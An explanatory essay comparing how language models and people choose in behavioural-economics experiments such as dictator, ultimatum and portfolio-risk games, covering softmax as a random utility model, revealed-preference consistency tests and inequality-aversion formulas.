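# Human-like preferences in AI systems and human decision-making: where behavioural economics models match and diverge

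## Behavioural economics and how a language model makes a choice

Behavioural economics studies how people actually make decisions, mostly by experiment, and compares the results with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would do. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists and computer scientists have run the same experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They ask a model to split a sum of money with a stranger, to choose between gambles, or to pick between a payment today and a larger one next month. They then describe its answers with the formulas economists fit to human choices. On these measures, some models look fairly human, while others look much more generous or more selfish than people. It is harder to tell whether models and people reach similar answers in similar ways.

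### The rational agent and its revision

Economic theory traditionally starts from an imaginary person, *Homo economicus*, who has a utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score. This agent picks the available outcome with the highest score. The formula stays the same over time and does not depend on how a question is worded. In the simplest version, only the agent's own money affects the score. Few economists ever thought this described real people, but the model is attractive because it gives definite predictions. A researcher can deduce what the agent would choose with a given budget and set of options, then compare that with what people do.

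Laboratory experiments from the 1980s onwards challenged the assumption of self-interest. *Social Preferences*, a review by Fehr and Charness (2023), explains that these experiments were designed to favour selfish choices. Players interacted only once and anonymously, so they could not earn a reputation or hope for a favour in return, and one option clearly paid the deciding player the most. Many people chose a different option, in some studies with as much as $10,000 at stake. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, by Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), pooled 31 studies that varied the sum of money and found that larger sums made people slightly less generous when the other player had no say, and made almost no difference when the other player could refuse the offer.

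Other experiments suggest that people are not simply kind. When several players compete for a deal with one partner, they raise their offers until the partner gets nearly everything. In repeated group games, cooperation often collapses in the last round. The same person may pay to help someone in one experiment and to hurt someone in another.

Economists responded by keeping the utility function but changing its inputs. Player *i*'s score became U(πᵢ, πⱼ), where πᵢ is the player's own payoff and πⱼ is the other person's. Economists call concern with what others receive "social preferences". One influential version, inequality aversion, lowers the score when outcomes are unequal, whether the player is ahead or behind. It can also account for the market results, because a single competitor in a crowded market has little power to make the outcome fairer and may as well take the money. Fehr and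 Charness conclude that a large majority of people have some form of social preferences.

### Four games

In the **dictator game**, one player divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient who has no say. A purely self-interested player would give nothing. On average, people give roughly 20 to 28% of the sum, depending on which review of the evidence one uses.

In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer would offer the smallest one. Larney and colleagues report that offers in industrialised societies average 40 to 50% of the sum, and that responders tend to regard offers below about 20 to 30% as unfair and reject them.

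In the **trust game**, a sender passes some of her money to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies it (often by three), and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a selfish sender who foresees this would send nothing. People do send money, and receivers return some of it, but usually too little, so senders lose money on average. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) traces this result back to the first study, in 1995. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications, with more than 23,000 participants in total, and found that the amount sent depends on whether the partner is simulated.

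In the **public goods game**, players choose how much to contribute to a common pot. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each token contributed returns two tokens to the group but only half a token to the contributor, so a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. Many people contribute anyway, then give less in later rounds.

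Researchers disagree about what that last pattern means. They usually interpret it as evidence that people are partly altruistic. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested a rival account, in which players start out confused about the rules and learn from their earnings which choices pay more. Across data from 237 published games, the learning account best explained how fast contributions fell. So even among people, contributions that look altruistic may come from confusion about the game.

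### From text to a choice

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed *Homo silicus* as a companion to *Homo economicus*. *Homo silicus* is a language model that a researcher gives money, information and preferences, then places in an economic situation to see what it does. The first draft of the paper used GPT-3, which has since been retired, and the current version covers dozens of newer models. The aim was to learn about people by trying out experiments cheaply on models before running them with human subjects. Much of the work since then has used the same method to study how a model answers when nobody tells it what to prefer.

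A language model might make human-like choices because of how developers train it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a vast amount of mostly human writing. That writing includes people haggling, complaining about prices and explaining their decisions, as well as the economics papers that report these same experiments. Developers then train the model further on human feedback. Evaluators rate its answers, a second system learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers score well. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do LLMs Want?* that this could bias a model towards whatever sounds fair or pleasing, which matters a good deal when the model is asked how to share money.

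Now suppose a prompt describes the dictator game and asks for "A" (keep everything) or "B" (split evenly). The model computes a logit, a raw score *u*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

τ is the temperature, a setting that the user can usually change. If B has a score of 2, A has a score of 1, and every other token is negligible, the model produces B 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. At temperatures close to zero, it produces the top-scoring token almost every time. Economists have long used the same formula to model noisy human choice, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proves that the match is exact. This is part of the justification for fitting utility functions to a model's answers.

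A language model writes a longer answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps can change its choice because they become part of the text from which it predicts the answer. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, studied eight models and found that a generous decision was more likely after steps that mentioned fairness or altruism, and less likely after steps that mentioned self-interest.

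Researchers can also add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person would. In one example, Cook and colleagues told the model to think like Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak, and then divide $510. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 political identities from socialist to libertarian and asked whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. As expected, the socialist personas objected strongly, while the libertarian personas mostly accepted the increase.

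### Choices without money

Experimental economists pay their subjects so that decisions have consequences. A person who gives away half of $510 in a paid experiment goes home with less money, but a language model can't be paid, so it loses nothing by giving money away. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) still recommend describing the payment rules, to keep the task comparable with the human one, but they suspect that models would answer much the same without them. For people, too, the evidence on whether real stakes lead to different choices than imaginary ones is inconclusive.

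"The model chose to give half" is shorthand for saying that the model's output, given this prompt, contained an offer of half. Cook and colleagues say that language models "don't actually want anything". They rely on revealed preference, the economist's practice of inferring a utility function from choices alone, which requires only that the choices be consistent enough for some such function to fit. Leng and Yuan likewise treat "self-interest" and "reciprocity" as labels for statistical patterns in the output. This position is defensible, since revealed preference never required observing people's thoughts either. But there are independent grounds for thinking that people care about money, while the only evidence for a model's preferences is its pattern of choices.

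The pattern depends on how the experimenter handles refusals and what form the answers take. Models sometimes refuse to play, on the grounds that an AI cannot accept payment or make its own decisions. Experimenters commonly discard such answers and repeat the game until they have enough valid ones, but only four of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how often this happened. When Wang and colleagues replaced an open question with a list of options, the choices of all four models they tested changed significantly in about half of the games.

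### One model run many times

A typical study gives a model the same prompt a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, and counts each run as one observation. Every run uses the same trained model and differs only in the random draw of tokens, even though the results look like data from a hundred people.

The random draw can contribute very little to a model's answer. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B rated someone's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". People's ratings of the "only" sentences varied as usual, with an average of 4.31 out of 5. The model, run 20 times on each prompt at temperature 1, gave a 5 every time, and on a subset of items its answers stayed highly stable up to temperature 2. Raising the temperature can only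 spread out probability that the model has already placed on other answers, and here it had placed almost none on them.

Other models vary more. In *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine cognition, repeated runs of GPT-5.2 recovered 72% of the variability among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. Even in the snow-shovel study, about half of the combinations of political identity and price produced the same answer in all 100 runs.

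Personas restore some of the missing variety, mostly the variety between types of people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared each one's answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's. The persona attributes explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, compared with 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models gave roughly the typical answer for a profile, and their answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with the individual's. Running the same persona repeatedly produced only 12% as much variation as the persona left unexplained among humans. The study measured survey attitudes, not decisions about dividing money, but there is no obvious reason to expect a different result in a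 dictator game.

Horton and colleagues counter that a language model resembles a random number generator more than an average. They say that a model trained on millions of reports of random draws between 0 and 1 would return many different numbers, not always 0.5. This seems right about what pre-training rewards, but the measured spreads suggest that finished assistants often keep only a fraction of that variety. Horton and colleagues have a better, practical answer to the objection that one model is one observation, which is to create many different agents, using different prompts and models, and choose the mixture to suit the population under study. Without a step like this, a thousand runs only show very precisely what one model does with one prompt.

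### Matching the choice and matching the process

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that an economic theory should be judged by its predictions, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. An expert billiards player shoots as if he had worked out the geometry, so a formula that assumes he did will predict his shots well even though he didn't. Gary Becker later argued similarly that economists can say people maximise utility without assuming that people know they are doing so or could explain their choices. Horton and colleagues apply Friedman's argument to *Homo silicus*, saying that debates about the realism of the simulation are somewhat moot if simulated experiments lead to useful discoveries about people.

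Two proposers in an ultimatum game illustrate what the defence leaves open. Each divides $10 and offers $5. One is an egalitarian who dislikes unequal outcomes. The other is a strategist who wants as much money as possible and believes that the responder will reject anything less than half. A utility function with enough inequality aversion fits both offers. If the responder loses the right to refuse, the game becomes a dictator game, in which the egalitarian still gives $5 and the strategist gives nothing. Because the formula described the strategist's choices "as if" she cared about equality, it wrongly predicts that she will still give $5.

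Cook and colleagues used the dictator game for this reason, and some of the explanations they collected are odd. In their version, the dictator kept the whole pot if the recipient refused the offer, so the dictator had no reason to fear a refusal. Microsoft's Phi 4 model nevertheless justified an offer of 40% by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, and wrote that it was betting on the other player to "accept something rather than nothing". Both rationales belong to the ultimatum game, and Cook and colleagues suspect that the models were drawing on published research in their training data. A written rationale may have little to do with the computation that produced the offer, so these passages cannot establish why the models made their offers. They are still a reason to hesitate before attributing Phi 4's 40% to a dislike of inequality.

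The claim that a language model chooses as people do is different from the claim that it chooses for the same reasons or by the same steps. Researchers can check the first by comparing the model's answers with people's. Matching answers are weak evidence for the second, because quite different processes can produce them. How much the second claim matters depends on the use. An economist piloting a questionnaire may need only the first to be true, provided that real subjects answer the questionnaire later. Someone who wants a model to bargain for them under rules that no experiment has tested needs to know whether its choices reflect a preference for equality or a strategy.

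## Estimating a model's preferences from its choices

To estimate a preference, an economist writes down a utility function with an unknown number in it, such as how strongly the chooser dislikes risk. She then offers the chooser many sets of options and finds the value that best fits the choices. People often answer differently when they face the same question twice, and so do language models at temperatures above zero. Economists usually account for this inconsistency with a random utility model, in which each option's score is a fixed part plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest score. The most common version is the multinomial logit, which Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s.

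### Softmax as a random utility model

The proof that softmax matches the multinomial logit, which Buchanan and Foster give in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, takes only a few steps. Suppose that every token *i* has a logit uᵢ, that a random shock εᵢ is added to it, and that the token with the highest total wins:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a shock below ε is exp(−exp(−ε)). Token *i* wins if, for every other token *j*,

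εⱼ < εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ

Hold εᵢ fixed for a moment. Because the shocks are independent, the chance that all these inequalities hold is the product of the separate chances:

∏ⱼ exp(−exp(−εᵢ) · exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ))

The next step is to average this over all possible values of εᵢ, weighting each by its probability density, exp(−εᵢ) · exp(−exp(−εᵢ)). The second factor in the density is exactly the term for *j = i* that was missing from the product, so the product now runs over the whole vocabulary. Writing t for exp(−εᵢ) and K for Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ), the average becomes

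P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

This is the softmax formula. The logits take the place of the fixed utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. (The match is between probabilities. The software that samples a token doesn't need to add Gumbel shocks to anything.)

Economists can't directly observe the fixed part of a person's utility or the noise, so they infer the fixed part from choices and assume a distribution for the noise. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a researcher can read the logits from a single run and knows the noise distribution because the sampling rule creates it. Companies with closed models usually reveal only the sampled answers, so the researcher must ask the same question many times and estimate the utilities statistically, as with people.

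The absolute size of a utility can't be estimated from choices alone. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying both the utility scores and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Only ratios are meaningful, such as how much extra return a chooser demands for a given amount of risk. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a single set of tastes to a model's choices because runs of one model differ only by sampling noise. It therefore rejects the "mixed" logit, which allows tastes to differ between individuals.

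### From logits to an attitude to risk

The proof is about tokens, and "A" and "B" are just labels. To get from the labels to the things they stand for, Buchanan and Foster add an assumption:

uᵢ = κVᵢ + ζ

Vᵢ is the utility of option *i*, and κ converts utility into logit units. ζ is the same for every token in a prompt, so it cancels from any comparison of two options. The assumption also requires κ to be the same across prompts.

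They applied this to investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the returns vary. If a chooser values a return of r at r − βr², then the expected utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

because the average of r² is σ² + μ². A positive β means that the chooser is averse to risk. At zero, only the expected return matters.

One of their prompts offers portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. In percentage points, σ² + μ² is 125 for A and 544 for B, so a chooser is indifferent when

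5 − 125β = 12 − 544β

This gives β = 7/419, or about 0.0167. A chooser with a higher β takes the safer portfolio A, and one with a lower β takes B. A single choice therefore shows only whether the chooser's β is above or below 0.0167. Other pairs have different break-even points, so choices between a few hundred pairs narrow β down.

For open-weight models, each pair also yields the gap between the two logits. Buchanan and Foster regressed this gap on the differences in μ and in σ² + μ². The first slope estimates κ and the second estimates −κβ, so the estimate of β is minus the second slope divided by the first. The researchers showed each of 680 pairs twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time, so that any constant bonus for the first option would cancel out. For closed models, they used 400 pairs, also in both orders, and sampled each order 20 times. The same steps would work for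 a utility function about sharing money or waiting for it, with different quantities in place of return and risk.

### Six tests of consistency

A regression will produce a β even for a chooser with no stable preferences, so Buchanan and Foster first put twelve models through six tests. Each model answered with a single token and no reasoning.

Completeness normally means that a chooser can rank any two options, but here it means that the model puts all its probability on the labels in the menu. Reflexivity requires that A and B get the same probability when they are the same portfolio. Monotonicity requires that the model give a higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk than the other. Transitivity requires that a model that favours *a* over *b* in one prompt and *b* over *c* in a second also favours *a* over *c* in a third. To test continuity, the researchers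 improved a portfolio in small steps, from worse than a fixed alternative to better than it, and looked for a point of indifference. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third portfolio, with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, leave the odds between those two unchanged.

Every model scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other scores, along with the estimates of β.

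| Model | Developer | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | Alibaba | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | Alibaba | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Google | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | Google | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Google | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |
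| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Meta | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Meta | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | Mistral AI | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
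| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |

The transitivity scores are high, but the test is lenient. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that a model gives each option a probability, so researchers must decide how high a probability counts as a preference. Buchanan and Foster counted anything above 50%, so their test treats 51% and 99% alike.

Reflexivity fails badly. A score near zero means that, given two identical portfolios, the model puts almost all its probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. That is true of identical portfolios, but their appendix shows that the bias also affects choices between different portfolios, where the model's preferences should decide. They counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the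 same position before and after the portfolios swapped places, which means position determined the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal utility by the formula.

The dominated third portfolio also had a large effect on some models. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 15 times in the odds between the original two portfolios, and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s 0.920 to a change of about 1.2 times. If the odds were a thousand to one beforehand, a model will still nearly always choose the same portfolio after a 15-fold change. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of preference is not.

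Softmax doesn't prevent this failure. Within one prompt, the odds between A and B depend only on their own two logits, but adding option C changes the prompt and can therefore change every logit. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured this effect in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, using models that sorted customer messages and news stories into categories. When a small Qwen model read all the options in one prompt, an extra option changed the odds between the original two by a factor of two to three. The odds barely changed when a model scored each option separately.

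People fail this test too. Rajput and colleagues note that adding a near-duplicate or an inferior decoy changes the odds between the options people already had. Order also affects people, though apparently not by much. It shifted their choices by about 4 percentage points in the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025).

### The estimates of risk aversion

All twelve models have a positive β, and the largest estimate is nearly four times the smallest. In the original example, portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B has a standard deviation of 20%. By the formula, Qwen 3 (8B) would switch to B once B's expected return reached 5.9%, while Ministral 3 would do so only at 9.1%.

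When B returns 12%, the formula ranks B higher for every model, but κ determines how reliably a model picks it. Gemma 4 has a κ of 1.48 and should choose B more than 99.9% of the time. Ministral's κ is only 0.098, so B leads by 0.22 logits, which is less than the model's average bonus of 0.38 for the option listed first. The fitted equation therefore predicts that Ministral will choose the safer portfolio 54% of the time when it is listed first and 35% when it is listed second.

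Buchanan and Foster say that risk aversion varies across developers. It varies across the models in their data, but little of that variation seems to be due to the developer. Google's three models range from 0.004 to 0.008, and OpenAI's two are 0.004 and 0.007.

Wording is a more serious problem. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open-weight models with two other versions of the prompt, one laid out as a compact list and one that replaced words such as "options" and "choose" with neutral synonyms. Gemma 4's estimated risk aversion stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with both new versions. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s fell from 0.0091 to 0.0058 with the synonyms and to 0.0002, close to indifference to risk, with the list. Llama's drop with the list is larger than the gap between the most and least risk-averse models in the original experiment. A ranking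 of models by risk aversion would need to average over many wordings to be reliable.

Reasoning also changes the estimates. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the smaller models to explain themselves before choosing, β fell for two and rose for two, and position bias increased in all four. However, in *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models complied more often with the axioms of rational choice when reasoning mode was on. (These axioms included completeness, transitivity, continuity and a different kind of independence, which concerns mixing gambles together.) They concluded that models without reasoning are often too inconsistent for their utilities to be estimated, and they estimated utilities only for models that reason. Both results can hold, because a model can reason its way to a consistent ranking of clearly different options and still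 favour the first of two similar ones.

### Installing a known preference

It is hard to check an estimate of risk aversion when nobody knows the true value. Buchanan and Foster got round this by creating models with a known target. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B), which means that they continued its training on a specific task, until the logit gap for each pair of portfolios matched the gap that a chosen β would produce:

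κ(Δμ − βΔR)

Here Δμ is the difference in expected return, and ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ². One target was 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and the other was 0.0045. Further terms in the training objective penalised the model for favouring options by their position, answering outside the menu, and reacting to a dominated third option.

On pairs absent from the training data, the estimator returned 0.000087 and 0.00456. Judging by the paper's standard errors, both estimates differ very slightly from their targets, but by too little to matter to an investor. Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to about 0.99. The irrelevant-alternatives score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for the nearly neutral model but fell to 0.80 for the other model.

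The experiment shows that the estimator can recover a utility function when a model has one, but not that ordinary Llama has one. An earlier version of the training, without most of the extra terms, hit both targets for β about equally well, yet the models scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on irrelevant alternatives. So β can be accurate even when a model's choices depend heavily on what else is in the menu.

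### How consistent are people?

Economists have a standard way to measure how consistent people's choices are, and *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to a language model. Suppose a shopper buys basket X when she could have afforded Y, and on another day buys Y when X would have been cheaper. If she always prefers more to less, no utility function can explain both purchases. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a longer chain of baskets. Sydney Afriat proved that choices obey the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits them. He also devised a score for partial consistency, which is 1 when there are no contradictions and 0.95 when the budgets would have to shrink by 5% to remove them all.

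Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. In the four versions of the task, the goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. GPT-3.5's average score was at least 0.997 in every version, while people's averages ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. People in earlier studies had averaged 0.918.

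GPT-3.5 was thus more consistent than people, but we can infer little from consistency about how the choices were made. A chooser who always spent 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, would score a perfect 1, because that rule maximises a simple utility function. GPT-3.5 responded to prices more than that, but its fitted preferences were very similar across the four tasks. The weight on the first good was between 0.50 and 0.51, and the parameter for how readily it swapped one good for the other was between 0.47 and 0.52. People's weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, the highest being the weight on their own payment against a stranger's, and their second parameter ranged from 0.33 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 seems more likely to have applied a single rule for dividing points, regardless of what they bought, than to have had separate tastes in each task.

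The effects of small changes in presentation support that suspicion. When Chen and colleagues wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", GPT-3.5's average score fell to about 0.9 in three tasks and to 0.70 in the sharing task. When they offered 11 ready-made divisions instead of a free choice, its scores fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the format was unfamiliar.

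Some newer models do not show this effect. Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks and found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.99 for consistency with or without a list of options. Lists still lowered the scores of two smaller models, and putting all 25 questions into one prompt lowered them more. Qwen 2.5 (7B), for example, fell from 0.98 to 0.74 on the risk task. Personas did not affect consistency in either study, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" reduced it substantially. It adds that tests with only two goods are fairly easy to pass.

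### Is a logit a utility?

The proof that softmax is a random utility model does not depend on money, risk or choice. It also applies when a model completes the sentence "The capital of France is", where nobody would call the logit for "Paris" a preference for Paris. Every token in the vocabulary has a "utility" in this sense, even tokens that make no sense as answers. The equivalence therefore lets economists use their usual formulas, but whether a logit measures the value of an option has to be tested empirically.

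There is decent evidence that the logit gap partly reflects a model's preference between two portfolios. In the open-weight models, return and risk explained 89 to 98% of the variation in logit gaps across the pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected for their estimates, and 48 to 71% across pairs drawn at random. Replacing A and B with other labels made no meaningful difference. But the gap between two identical portfolios should be zero, and for most models it isn't, so part of the gap comes from the position or the label. Swapping the options removes the average bonus for coming first, but it can't fully correct for a bonus that varies with the portfolios, as it did in several of these models.

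Another risk of reading logits is that the first token may not match what the model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, especially on sensitive questions that invite refusals. Buchanan and Foster reduced this risk by ending the prompt with "I choose Option", so that a letter was the natural next token. Even so, Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

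*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) reports the most demanding test. It dropped the Gumbel noise and the formula for V, and tested whether any mixture of fixed rankings could produce a model's choices. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose from 8,807 menus of Apple Watches, 2,000 times per menu, with the order shuffled each time. No mixture of rankings fitted either model's choices, and GPT-6 Luna was further from a fit. Each model's next token follows a random utility model exactly within any one prompt, but the utilities change with the menu. Because the order was shuffled, a simple preference for the first item can't be the cause. With more than 17 million answers per model, the test could detect quite small departures from random utility. The same test did not reject the random utility model for people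 in a pilot experiment on choice overload (p = 0.14), but that experiment had only 301 menus, so it can't show that people are more consistent than the models.

A utility function that fails such tests can still be useful for prediction. Yamin and colleagues asked four models to diagnose patients or defer the decision, and estimated how heavily each model penalised a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Combined with each model's own estimate of the probability of illness, these penalties reproduced 61 to 82% of its decisions. The penalties that the models stated when asked reproduced 24 to 60%. The fitted penalties had an advantage because the researchers had chosen them to match those decisions, but the difference was large for three of the four models.

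The estimated costs changed with the prompt, however. Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of illness to the question, which should change a model's beliefs but not its preferences. On that assumption, they predicted how much each model's decisions would improve, but the predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating revealed-preference tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. These results suggest that this is the safer interpretation, and that a fitted β or cost is best reported with the prompt that produced it.

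## Sharing money with someone who cannot refuse

The dictator game is the simplest test of whether a chooser cares about anyone else, because the recipient has no say and so a gift can't be a tactic. Language models given the game most often split the money equally. People give less on average and vary far more. An equal split could reflect fairness, other motives, or just a habit of answering "half".

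### Utility functions that include the other player

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the most widely used formula for inequality aversion in 1999. With two players, player *i*'s utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the player's own payoff and xⱼ is the other person's. The player's utility falls by α for every dollar she is behind the other person and by β for every dollar she is ahead. (This β is unrelated to the β that measured risk aversion in portfolio choices.) Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α ≥ β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with a β above 1 would throw away her own money to reduce her lead.

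Now suppose that a dictator divides a pot of 1 and gives away a share *p*. As long as *p* is below one half, she is ahead by 1 − 2p, and her utility is

U(p) = (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)p

Each dollar she gives costs her a dollar but narrows the gap by two. If β is below one half, every gift lowers her utility, so she keeps everything. If β is above one half, every gift raises it until the shares are equal. Beyond that point she is behind, and her utility becomes

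U(p) = (1 − p) − α(2p − 1)

This falls as *p* rises, so she never gives more than half. Under the formula, a dictator gives either nothing or half, unless her β is exactly one half, in which case she is indifferent between all offers from nothing to half.

The main alternative comes from Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, who in 2002 described utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs:

Uᵢ = (1 − w)xᵢ + w · xⱼ

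The weight *w* depends on whether the player is ahead or behind, and extra terms can represent rewarding kindness or punishing unkindness. When the player is ahead, this is the Fehr-Schmidt formula rearranged, with *w* equal to β. When she is behind, Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes *w* negative, so she would pay to reduce a richer person's payoff. Charness and Rabin allow *w* to be positive, so she might help someone better off because she cares about the total. In an ordinary dictator game the total is fixed, and an equal split is consistent with both models.

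### What people give

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) takes its human benchmark from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier experiments. Dictators in those experiments gave away about 28% of the money on average, but few gave that amount. More than a third gave nothing, about one in six split the money equally, and about one in twenty gave everything away.

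Fehr and Schmidt's formula captures this only roughly. They suggested that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. By the rule above, 60% of dictators would keep everything and 40% would split equally, for an average gift of 20%. To account for gifts between nothing and half, some economists have made the penalties curved, so that doubling the gap more than doubles the penalty.

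*Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 85 sets of estimates from 26 articles. The average penalty was 0.43 for having less than the other person and 0.29 for having more. A revision later that year, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, covered 40 articles and raised the averages to 0.47 and 0.33. With a penalty of 0.29, someone who is ahead would spend about 41 cents to give the other person an extra dollar. Because that penalty is below one half, a dictator with exactly average preferences would keep the whole pot. The average gift is well above zero because a large minority of people have penalties high enough to make them share.

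### Ten models, three versions of the prompt

Cook and colleagues, most of them economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tested ten open-weight models on their version of the game, in which the dictator keeps the whole pot after a refusal. They collected about 120 answers from each model, varying the size of the pot and sometimes asking for a rationale.

They also ran a control, the "pie game", in which the recipient chooses which of the two shares to take. An equal split is then both the fair choice and the selfish one, because a greedy divider ends up with the smaller share. All eight models they tested on it offered close to half. The models could therefore produce a sensible division, although a model that always answered "half" would also have passed.

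Three wordings of the dictator game produced different results. In the first-person version, the pot "must be divided between us", so the recipient is the user. In the third-person version, the model is Player A and the recipient is Player B. In the advisor version, the model helps Player A decide. The table shows average offers from Cook and colleagues' regressions for prompts that did not ask for a rationale.

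| Model | First person | Third person | Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 30% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% | 35% |

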